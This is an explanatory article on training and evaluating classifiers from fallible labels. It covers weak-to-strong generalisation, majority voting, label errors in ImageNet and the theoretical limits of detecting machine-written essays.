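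Twenty-five of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. Goldberg had tested these formulas on the same patients he used to build them, but that doesn't explain their advantage. When he fitted each formula to a seventh of the patients and tested it on the others, 79% of the formulas were still more accurate than the psychologists.

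The psychologist's formula has an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, which is the product of two numbers. One is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses from the questionnaire (0.46), and the other is how closely the psychologist's formula matches that best one (0.68 on average). The psychologist's own ratings correlate with their formula at only about 0.77, which lowers the figure to 0.24. Some departures from the formula reflect good judgment, such as noticing a telling combination of scores, and these add back 0.04 or 0.05. The formula is more accurate than the psychologist if the psychologist loses more through inconsistency than they gain through insights the formula cannot express.

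Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes inconsistency, and it worked better, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to the average reached only 0.33, presumably because little inconsistency was left to remove. Goldberg also quotes Cronbach and Gleser's (1965) warning that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information means, a formula based on their judgments will contain it too.

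The improvement is small, and the 25 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. The "true" diagnoses were also clinical judgments. Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient groups as "uncontaminated", which presumably means the questionnaire had not influenced the diagnosis. The typical formula was much more accurate than the typical psychologist in one of these groups (42 patients) and slightly more accurate in another (77 patients). In the largest (181 patients), the typical psychologist was more accurate, by 0.20 to 0.13.

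People can also contribute by choosing what information a detector uses, without labelling any examples. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a university admissions committee whose ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with how faculty later rated the students. A formula that gave equal weight to three measures people had chosen as relevant (test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college) had a correlation of 0.48 with the same faculty ratings.

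### Small models in the role of people

A linear formula can only reweigh the clues people give it. A modern neural network may already have learned better ones, because developers usually train it on a huge quantity of text or images before giving it any labels for the task. This pretraining gives the network internal features that separate many kinds of examples, so even rather bad labels may be enough to indicate which of these distinctions people care about.

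Weak-to-strong generalisation is the case in which a more capable model, trained on a weaker model's labels, becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment that most later studies have copied. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available, they let a small model stand in for the people:

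1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do.

They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

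This is 0 if the student is as accurate as its supervisor, 1 if it is as accurate as it would have been with correct labels, and negative if it is less accurate than its supervisor. Goldberg's typical formula recovered about a sixth of the gap between the psychologist's correlation of 0.28 and the best possible correlation of 0.46, by the same calculation.

Burns and colleagues used 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between that supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, student models recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer,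 they recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues also changed the training method to reinforce the student's confident answers even where they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

People are good at most of these tasks, and GPT-4's pretraining text contains many examples of people doing them. It might be much harder to get a model to detect a property that nobody can detect. An additional experiment with photographs answers part of this objection, because the student, a network called DINO, had learned from images without any labels. Its supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, named the object in a photograph correctly 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same network trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42%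 of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and 74.9%. But people can easily recognise the objects in these photographs.

Burns and colleagues also tested random against systematic errors directly, by changing the type of mistake while keeping the number of mistakes the same. In one setup, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead used correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor's own labels, the student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, which returned it to about the supervisor's original accuracy.

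They then made the supervisor's mistakes as easy to copy as possible by adding to every question a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer. The average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the altered training method, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

This matters for human labels because a large language model is trained on a great deal of human writing and may be able to predict what people would say, including their mistakes. A detector of machine-written essays could then learn to predict whether a reader would suspect an essay instead of whether a machine wrote it. In the main experiments, however, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suspect that this is because models have difficulty imitating other models' mistakes, and warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate.

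### Why a student can overtake its supervisor

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simplified case mathematically. Its artificial images contain easy clues, hard clues or both, along with irrelevant noise. Suppose the task is to recognise dogs, and the face is an easy clue and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is too simple a network to use hard clues, so it guesses when an image has only those. The student is a network that can use both kinds. It can become more accurate than its supervisor only if some images contain both. The supervisor labels these images correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from the labels that the tail also indicates a dog, so it can then recognise dogs whose faces are hidden.

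The same could happen with essays. Suppose annotators recognise machine-written essays only by a few overused words, but these essays also tend to have an unusual rhythm that nobody notices. A detector trained on the annotators' labels could learn the rhythm and use it to recognise machine-written essays that lack those words. This would not work if the rhythm appeared only in essays without the words, because the annotators' labels for those essays would be no better than guesses.

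In Oh and colleagues' model, the student's success also depends on how much data it has and how long it trains. With few examples, it memorises the noise in each image, which can ruin its accuracy, depending on how many examples it has. With many examples, it learns the real clues early and makes almost no errors on new images, although it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. If training continues until it matches every label, its error rate rises to about the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but they could find that moment only by checking against correct labels.

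Another approach asks which of the supervisor's mistakes the student is able to copy. Suppose the labels are numbers, such as degrees of suspicion, and the student is a linear formula. Training finds the formula that comes closest to the supervisor's labels. The student therefore copies the part of the supervisor's mistakes that such a formula can express and drops the rest. If the student could also express the truth perfectly, then by the same geometry as Pythagoras's theorem,

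supervisor's squared error = student's squared error + squared disagreement between them

The student's improvement then equals its disagreement with the supervisor. If the supervisor's average squared error is 5 and the average squared disagreement is 2, the student's error is 3. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this reasoning to other measures of error, and proves that under certain assumptions the improvement is at least as large as the disagreement. Its results for classification require a supervisor that is already fairly accurate and whose stated confidence matches how often it is right.

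These results also explain why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two situations in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if it cannot express the largest part of their mistakes, and 6 if it can. In the second case it does worse than they do because it copies most of their mistakes and adds an error of its own by being too simple to express the whole truth.

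### Unfamiliar examples and unreliable remedies

The original experiments trained and tested all the models on the same kind of data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied supervisors that have to label unfamiliar examples, as a radiologist might with scans from a new machine. Their supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 types of distortion. For 11 of those types, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. They don't establish exactly why, but a supervisor that repeatedly misreads one type of distorted picture makes systematic errors, which a student can learn.

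Their remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on labels from several supervisors. It starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree and gradually learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, without access to correct labels, and it performed better than other methods on unfamiliar data. But it depends on some of the supervisors being reliable on the new examples. If they all make the same mistake, the examples on which they agree will contain it.

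Results also vary widely between tasks, even without unfamiliar data. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on labels from GPT-2. They compared ordinary training, the confidence method from 2023 and their own method on three question sets, which test science knowledge (SciQ), reading (BoolQ) and common sense (CosmosQA).

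| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student's accuracy, ordinary training | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy with correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| Gap recovered, ordinary training | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Gap recovered, confidence method | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Gap recovered, Lang and colleagues' method | 65% | 15% | 35% |

The supervisor was about equally accurate on all three tasks, so nobody could have predicted from its accuracy alone that the student would improve by 13 points on SciQ and by only one on BoolQ. The confidence method, which helped on the other two tasks, made the student worse than its supervisor on BoolQ. In Lang and colleagues' method, the student estimates whether it can already answer a question correctly, and uses its own answer as the label if it probably can. This gave the best results on all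 three tasks. But the student learned to make these estimates from other question sets with correct labels, so the method doesn't rely on mistaken labels alone.

Replacing the supervisor's labels with better ones from the student is a form of label refinement. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, studied a version in which the strong model sees some of the weak model's answers and then writes its own. They asked whether the result is consistent, meaning that it gets as close as desired to the correct answer given enough data. In their theory, a language model has several "concepts", or ways of answering, and the desired model uses the same concepts as the existing one in different proportions. Nobody can observe which concept produced a given answer.

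Under these assumptions, neither label refinement nor ordinary training on weak labels is consistent. With refinement, the weak model's answers make the right concept more probable, but the wrong concepts keep some probability unless the answers rule them out completely. Ordinary training combines the strong model's existing biases with the weak model's mistakes, and more data doesn't generally remove the resulting bias. Somerstep and colleagues describe a consistent procedure, but they regard it as idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. An inconsistent method can still be useful, since its labels may be much better than the original ones. Ordinary training on weak labels does succeed in other theoretical settings, so whether this result applies to real models depends on whether they resemble these mixtures of concepts.

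### Checking whether the student has improved

In all these experiments, the researchers had correct labels, so they could measure whether the student had become more accurate than its supervisor. People who want to detect a property they cannot see would not have those labels. They could still measure how far the student and the supervisor disagree. But in the equation for squared errors, that disagreement equals the student's improvement only if the student is able to express the truth, which nobody can confirm without knowing something about the truth.

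Li and Cai prove that it can be impossible to determine from the available data whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. They construct two situations with the same examples, the same labels from two supervisors and the same trained students, but different true labels, which are unknown. In the first situation, one supervisor's student has an average squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's. In the second, the same student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. Because the available data are identical, no method can distinguish the two situations, however many unlabelled examples it uses.

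Some correct labels are therefore necessary, but perhaps not many. For the linear students that Li and Cai study, the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how much their students differ, not on the size of the student. Checking a finished detector can also require few correct labels. Suppose people are known to be 60% accurate, and a detector trained on a million of their labels gets 75 out of 100 independently labelled essays right. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 66% to 83%, so 100 reliable labels are enough to show that the detector is more accurate than people on essays of that kind.

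## Can agreement among fallible judges replace the true answer?

When developers have no reliable labels, they often ask several people about each example and treat the most common answer as correct. The resulting labels can be far more accurate than any one person's answers, but if most of the people make the same mistake, the label will be wrong.

### Majority votes

In 1785, Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more accurate than its members. His theorem assumes that the judges answer a yes-or-no question and that each is right with the same probability *q*. Their mistakes must also be independent, meaning that when one judge is wrong about an essay, the others are no more likely to be wrong about it. If *q* is above 0.5, the majority is more accurate than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

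The majority of three judges is right if all three are right or exactly two of them are, which has probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*). For judges who are 55% accurate, this is about 57%, so three judges are hardly better than one. But the majority of 101 such judges is right about 84% of the time.

| Each judge's accuracy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |
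| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Voting also magnifies a tendency to be wrong, as the first row shows. And it does nothing for judges who are purely guessing.

The theorem fails if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose every judge is wrong about the same 20% of essays, perhaps because a person wrote them in an ornate style. On the other 80%, each judge is right 68.75% of the time, independently of the other judges, so each is still 55% accurate overall. The majority of 101 judges will get nearly all of the other essays right, for an overall accuracy of about 80%, and even a million judges could not exceed 80%.

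Usually the overlap is only partial. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the share of *N* judges who are right, when the average correlation between any two judges' being right is *ρ*:

*q*(1 − *q*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the number of judges grows, and the share who are right settles at *q*. If *ρ* is 0.1, 101 judges have the same variance as about nine independent ones, and adding more judges can never bring the variance below that of ten independent ones. This is a rough guide, because the variance alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right.

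*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives an exact ceiling on the accuracy of judges' combined vote when their errors are correlated in one particular way. In its model, a judge errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and part of the variation in that score is common to all the judges. If each judge is 80% accurate and half of the variation is common, the ceiling is about 88%, however many judges vote.

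It is cheap to use many language models as judges, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to err together, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't always select the right answer. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. Still, if their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each only 70% accurate would be 95% accurate.

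Choosing the voters carefully doesn't necessarily help. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-member juries from its five best models and tested how accurately each jury decided whether an answer was correct. The best jury was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model.

### Estimating accuracy without any true answers

A simple vote counts every judge equally. It would be better to give more weight to the accurate judges, and under certain assumptions, developers can identify them from the verdicts alone.

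In the simplest case, three independent judges label a folder with equal numbers of human and machine essays. Each judge is right with the same probability *a* on both kinds of essay. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If each pair agrees on 68% of the essays and the judges do better than chance, *a* must be 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

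However, *a* = 0.2 also gives 68%. If every judge swapped the words "human" and "machine", they would agree exactly as often as before. Their verdicts can therefore show that they are noticing something, but we have to assume that they are right more often than wrong.

The same approach works for judges of unequal ability. Write *c* = 2*a* − 1 for a judge's advantage over guessing, which is 0 for a coin and 1 for a perfect judge. If two judges agree on a share *A* of the essays, then 2*A* − 1 equals the product of their advantages. Three judges form three pairs and so give three products, which are enough to find the three advantages:

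| Pair of judges | Agreement | Product of their advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ann and Cara | 58% | 0.16 |
| Ben and Cara | 56% | 0.12 |

Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of her advantage, 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Her advantage is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for Ben and 60% for Cara.

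These estimates can improve the labels. When Ann disagrees with both of the others, she is right 60% of the time, so the best rule is always to follow her. That rule is 90% accurate, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote. Two judges would not have been enough to make the estimates, because their rate of agreement gives only the product of their two advantages, and many different pairs of advantages have the same product.

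Real judges may also be better at recognising one class than the other. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a general method for this problem, which they applied to doctors' assessments of patients before surgery. For the essays, it works as follows:

1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing their verdicts with the provisional labels.
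3. Use these error rates to calculate how likely each essay is to be machine-written, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate.
4. Treat these probabilities as the new provisional labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this kind of method latent class analysis because the true class is latent, or hidden. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two medical tests can be enough if both are given to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population yields four combinations of results. Their proportions must add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary in each population, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: the frequency of the disease in each population, and the true and false positive rates of each test. The number of unknowns stays at six only if each test is equally accurate in both populations and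 the two tests' errors are independent.

### Why the verdicts may not reveal a shared mistake

Three judges who each give a yes-or-no verdict can produce eight combinations of verdicts, which have seven free proportions. There are also seven unknowns: how common machine-written essays are, and each judge's true and false positive rates. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven proportions, leaving no data to test whether the judges' mistakes are independent.

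The three judges who agree on 68% of the essays might recognise machine writing 80% of the time. Or they might recognise ornate prose 80% of the time and call it machine-written. If half of the essays in each class are ornate, they would then be right about authorship only half the time. Each combination of verdicts would be exactly as common in the first case as in the second, so no analysis of the verdicts can tell the two cases apart. The method correctly estimates that the judges are 80% accurate at detecting something, but it can't establish what they are detecting.

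Adding more judges sometimes exposes a problem. With four, there are fifteen free proportions and only nine unknowns, so the data might show, for example, that two judges who trained together agree too often. But 100 judges who all recognised ornate prose, each making independent mistakes about it, would fit the assumptions perfectly even if they were supposed to be judging something else.

Independence is more plausible for measurements that go wrong for different reasons, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Hui and Walter's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis. Both depend on the same immune reaction, so a patient whose immune system fails to react could get a false negative on both.

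A few independent labels would distinguish the two explanations for the essays. On 30 essays of known origin, a judge with 80% accuracy will get about 24 right, while one who only detects ornate prose will get about 15.

### Testing a detector against a flawed answer key

If developers treat the majority's answers as ground truth, they score a detector by how often it agrees with those answers. If the majority is right on 90% of essays and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, a detector that is 98% accurate agrees with the majority on 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88.4% of essays.

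| Detector | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes on 10% of essays | 90% | 82% |
| Makes independent mistakes on 2% of essays | 98% | 88.4% |
| Is always right | 100% | 90% |
| Is right where the key is right, and copies half of its mistakes | 95% | 95% |
| Copies every answer in the key | 90% | 100% |

As long as the mistakes are independent, the scores are too low but the ranking is correct. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that a key with accuracy *q* multiplies the gap between two such detectors by 2*q* − 1. With *q* = 0.9, the gap between the 98% detector and the perfect one shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6.

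Dorner and Hardt also find that, for choosing the better of two detectors, it is usually better to label more test examples once each than to have several people label each example. For example, 3,000 verdicts could cover 3,000 essays once each or 1,000 essays three times each. If each annotator is 80% accurate, a majority of three is 89.6% accurate, which makes the measured gap between the detectors 1.32 times as large. But testing on three times as many essays reduces the random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger improvement. Dorner and Hardt prove the result for sufficiently large budgets, and a search through almost five billion smaller cases found no exception.

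The result holds only if the worse detector has not learned the answer key's mistakes. If it has, it may score higher than the better detector, and a larger test will then make choosing the worse one more certain. Collecting several labels per example can help if the annotators' mistakes are random enough for a vote to remove them.

### Wrong labels in ImageNet

For over a decade, researchers have compared image-recognition programs using ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They usually test on a set of 50,000 photographs, each with one label. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched this set and nine others for wrong labels (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). A program used a trained model's predictions to flag doubtful labels, and five online workers checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the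 largest sets. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. On average across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and in ImageNet nearly 6% were.

Correcting these mistakes hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 networks, but it almost reversed their ranking on the photographs whose labels were corrected. On those photographs, a large network called NASNet fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, since a network that gives the original label for one of these photographs cannot also give the corrected one. Still, it shows that NASNet reproduced the mistaken labels more often than ResNet-18 did, and was marked correct for doing so.

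Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 photographs from scratch. They trained seven annotators, gave them suggestions from several models, and revised the instructions whenever a difficult case came up. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including 3.8% of photographs that show none of the 1,000 kinds of object. A third of the photographs show more than one kind, so a single label is incomplete even when correct.

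The table compares two of the tested models. EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's own labels, while GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model. The last two rows cover only photographs with a single valid label.

| | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by the original labels | 91.3% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy by the new labels | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| By the new labels, where the original label was right | 96.9% | 80.9% |
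| By the new labels, where the original label was wrong | 35.6% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 is far better than the other model on the correctly labelled photographs but clearly worse on the mislabelled ones, as we would expect if it had learned some of ImageNet's regular mistakes. The mislabelled photographs are also harder, since every model did badly on them, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why EVA-02 did worse than the other model there.

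The new labels may also be wrong, because the annotators were amateurs at identifying wildlife and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. In an earlier exercise on difficult photographs, GPT-4o sometimes disagreed with the annotators. They accepted its answer or added it to their own in about half of these cases, and rejected it in the rest.

ImageNet labelled a photograph of a snake as a Saharan horned viper, which to most people looks almost identical to an American species, the sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues used a reverse image search to trace the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so the snake was a sidewinder. They needed evidence from outside the picture because even a hundred annotators who couldn't tell the species apart would not have settled which one it showed.

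Agreement among detectors can at least help people find mistakes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, selected the 1,892 ImageNet photographs for which 66 networks all rejected the original label. Of those on which Volkov and colleagues' annotators had reached a decision, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. But in the other 39%, the networks had all rejected a valid label, often because the photograph showed several objects. Replacing the label whenever all the networks reject it would therefore introduce many mistakes.

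Guo also compared the new labels with an earlier relabelling, which counted 15.7% of the original labels as wrong. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the photographs. Audits differ partly because they define errors differently. Northcutt and colleagues had experts check a sample more carefully and estimated that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, but they counted a photograph with two valid labels as an error.

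### Can annotators certify a detector that is better than they are?

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to show that a detector is more accurate than the average annotator without any true answers. They calculate the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest the detector could have, and check whether the detector's is higher.

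How often annotators agree limits how accurate they can be. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they cannot both be right more often than they agree. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right about an example, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Under this assumption, two annotators with accuracy *a* are both right at least *a*² of the time, so *a* is at most the square root of their rate of agreement. If annotators agree on 80% of examples, their average accuracy is at most √0.80, or 89.4%.

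The lower limit on the detector's accuracy comes from its score, which is how often it agrees with the annotators' combined answer, such as their majority vote. When that answer is wrong, the detector is marked right for repeating the mistake and wrong for giving the correct answer. Xu and colleagues assume that in these cases the detector gives the correct answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. Wrong combined answers then lower its score at least as much as they raise it, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its score. Under this assumption, a detector that agrees with the combined answer on 93% of examples is at least 93% accurate, which makes it more accurate than the annotators, whose accuracy can't be above 89.4%.

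The square root of the agreement between different annotators is a valid limit on their average accuracy if they are equally accurate. Otherwise, their average accuracy could be slightly higher. Xu and colleagues also give a stricter limit that avoids this problem by counting each annotator as agreeing perfectly with themselves, which raises the limit more when there are fewer annotators. With three annotators, the average agreement rises from 80% to 86.7% and the limit to 93.1%, so the detector at 93% would fall just below it.

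The number of test examples matters too, because measured agreement varies by chance. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the minimum confidence that the detector really is better. Under the first limit, the minimum confidence for the 93% detector would be only about 35% with 1,000 examples, but over 99.9% with 10,000.

They tested both assumptions on artificial images with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in each of 100 images of 20 to 40 coloured objects, and the most common shape in each of another 100 images. The average worker was 83.6% accurate on colours and 54.2% on shapes. As the method requires, a worker was somewhat more likely to be right when another worker was right. When the workers' combined answer was wrong about a shape, the better of two networks was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. Judging by these percentages, there were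 probably only 19 such images.

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on two language tasks:

| Task | Limit for the average annotator | Stricter limit | Best detector's agreement with the combined answer | Confidence that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | over 99.9% |

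The evidence from the artificial images doesn't transfer well to these tasks. Computer-generated images come with exact counts, so a network can learn colours and shapes without copying human mistakes. The language models, however, had learned from human labels of the same kind as those in the test, so they could easily have picked up the annotators' mistakes, which the second assumption rules out.

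In the earlier example of annotators with strongly systematic mistakes, the detector learned those mistakes. The annotators were 60% accurate, and the detector was only 50% accurate. The annotators agree with each other on 70% of essays, so the method puts their accuracy at 83.7% at most. With enough annotators, their majority vote matches the detector's answers, so the detector scores 100% against it and easily passes the method's test.

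The method fails differently if the annotators are guessing, because even a perfect detector cannot pass. Two annotators who guess at random between two labels agree half the time, so the limit for annotators is √0.5, or 70.7%, but a perfect detector agrees with the guessers' combined answer only half the time. Annotators who are slightly better than guessing can be enough, but only in large numbers. If they are independent and 55% accurate, a perfect detector will pass only with about 30 or more of them per essay, because the majority answer of a smaller group is wrong too often.

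Judges who are guessing but agree for a bad reason are worse than coin flips. The judges who recognised ornate prose agreed on 68% of essays, which gives a limit of 82.5%. With enough such judges, a detector of ornate prose would agree with their majority almost every time and pass, even though neither the detector nor the judges can detect machine writing.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few correct labels to check the assumptions. A developer who can collect them could also use them to measure the detector's accuracy directly.

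### What a writer felt and what readers agree on

Emotions are an extreme case because the writer has information that no reader has. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected about 58,000 Reddit comments and had 82 people label them with 27 emotions or "neutral". At least three people read each comment, and if no two of them chose the same emotion, two more read it. The labellers were asked to identify the emotions the writer expressed, but they saw only the comment, not its author or the forum it came from.

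Before training and testing a detector, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one person had chosen. The data include no statements from the writers about what they felt. The detector, based on a language model called BERT, had an average F1 score of 0.46 across the categories. F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The score was 0.86 for gratitude, where words like "thanks" are a strong clue, and 0 for grief, the rarest emotion in the collection.

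In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski compared the individual annotators with the same consensus labels and found that the detector scored higher than 87% of the annotators. The detector had trained on consensus labels, while the annotators were trying to say what the writer expressed, so its higher score doesn't show that it reads emotions better than people do. As Kucharski points out, the detector had at best learned to predict the result of the researchers' rule for combining verdicts.

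One of his examples is the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people gave five different answers. One chose excitement and joy, for example, another chose approval and relief, and another chose gratitude. Only two of the five chose approval, but it became the label because no other emotion got more than one vote. The writer might have felt relieved, annoyed or both.

Demszky and colleagues also tested their detector on ISEAR, a collection of people's descriptions of times they had felt a particular emotion. With only 100 or 200 ISEAR examples to learn from, a detector first trained on the Reddit labels did significantly better than one that had not been. The readers' consensus must therefore contain some information about what writers feel, but the result doesn't show that the detector recognises those feelings better than the readers do.

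For some quantities, the consensus is the true answer. Kucharski mentions LIBOR, an interest rate that was an average of estimates submitted by banks. He contrasts emotions with the weight of an ox, which visitors guessed in a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the average could be checked by weighing the ox, which came to 1,198 pounds.

The nearest equivalent for emotions is to ask the writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' labels of their own emotions with labels from human readers and language models. Readers and models both often failed to match the writers, but the models did better in nearly every comparison. Readers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, and models did slightly better when told about the writer's background. Writers can misjudge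 or misreport their feelings, so their labels may be wrong. But because these labels don't come from other readers, they can be used to show that a model understands writers better than readers do, which a consensus of readers could not show.

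## What limits every detector, human or machine?

Even perfect labels are useless to a detector if the examples contain no trace of the property. Suppose a school uses birth certificates to label every essay by whether its author was born on an odd or an even day of the month. A program could memorise the labels for a million training essays, but it would still be right only half the time on new ones, because the day of the month people are born on presumably has no effect on how they write.

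Most properties leave some trace, but it may be too weak to settle every case.

### The lowest achievable error

Suppose human and machine essays differ only in style (plain or ornate) and rhythm (even or uneven). The table sorts 100 essays from each source.

| Kind of essay | Human-written | Machine-written | Best verdict | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, uneven | 55 | 5 | Human | 5 |
| Plain, even | 10 | 30 | Machine | 10 |
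| Ornate, uneven | 25 | 15 | Human | 15 |
| Ornate, even | 10 | 50 | Machine | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 40 |

The best rule is to name whichever source is more common for that kind of essay. It gets 40 of 200 essays wrong, or 20%. Essays of the same kind give no further clue to their source, so no judge, whether a teacher or a neural network, can do better in the long run, even knowing every number in the table.

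Readers who notice only the style will call ornate essays machine-written and be right 65% of the time. A detector that also uses the rhythm can be right at most 80% of the time. A better algorithm or more training data can bring it closer to that limit, but not past it. If the readers learned to use both clues, no detector could beat them.

The limit depends on how much the two sources overlap. The usual measure is the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here that event is "the rhythm is even", which is true of 80% of machine essays and 20% of human ones, so the TV is 0.6. As Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?*, an introduction to the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, the lowest achievable error for two equally common classes is

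½ × (1 − TV)

which is again 20%. An error of zero requires a TV of 1, meaning that no text a person might write could also have come from the machine.

The limit also depends on what the judge sees. Suppose the teacher can open each document's edit history, which shows a large block of pasted text for 70% of machine essays and 10% of human ones, whatever their style and rhythm. With the history alone, the teacher would be right 80% of the time, and combining it with the text raises the limit to 84%. Extra information can never lower the limit, since the judge can ignore it. Schnell compares this with Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator who is unsure can ask another question. A teacher can do the same by talking to the student, which isn't possible for a program that only receives the finished essay.

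Nobody has such a table for real essays, so nobody knows the real limit. If a detector is right with probability *a* on two equally common classes, the TV must be at least 2*a* − 1, as Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. But a detector's failure doesn't set a maximum for the TV, because it may just be a bad detector. So when ophthalmologists did no better than chance at identifying sex from retinal photographs, the result did not show how much information about sex the photographs contain.

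### How far apart the two sources must be

Whatever cutoff a detector uses, its true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by no more than the TV, because "the detector flags this text" is itself an event. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to prove that for any detector

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

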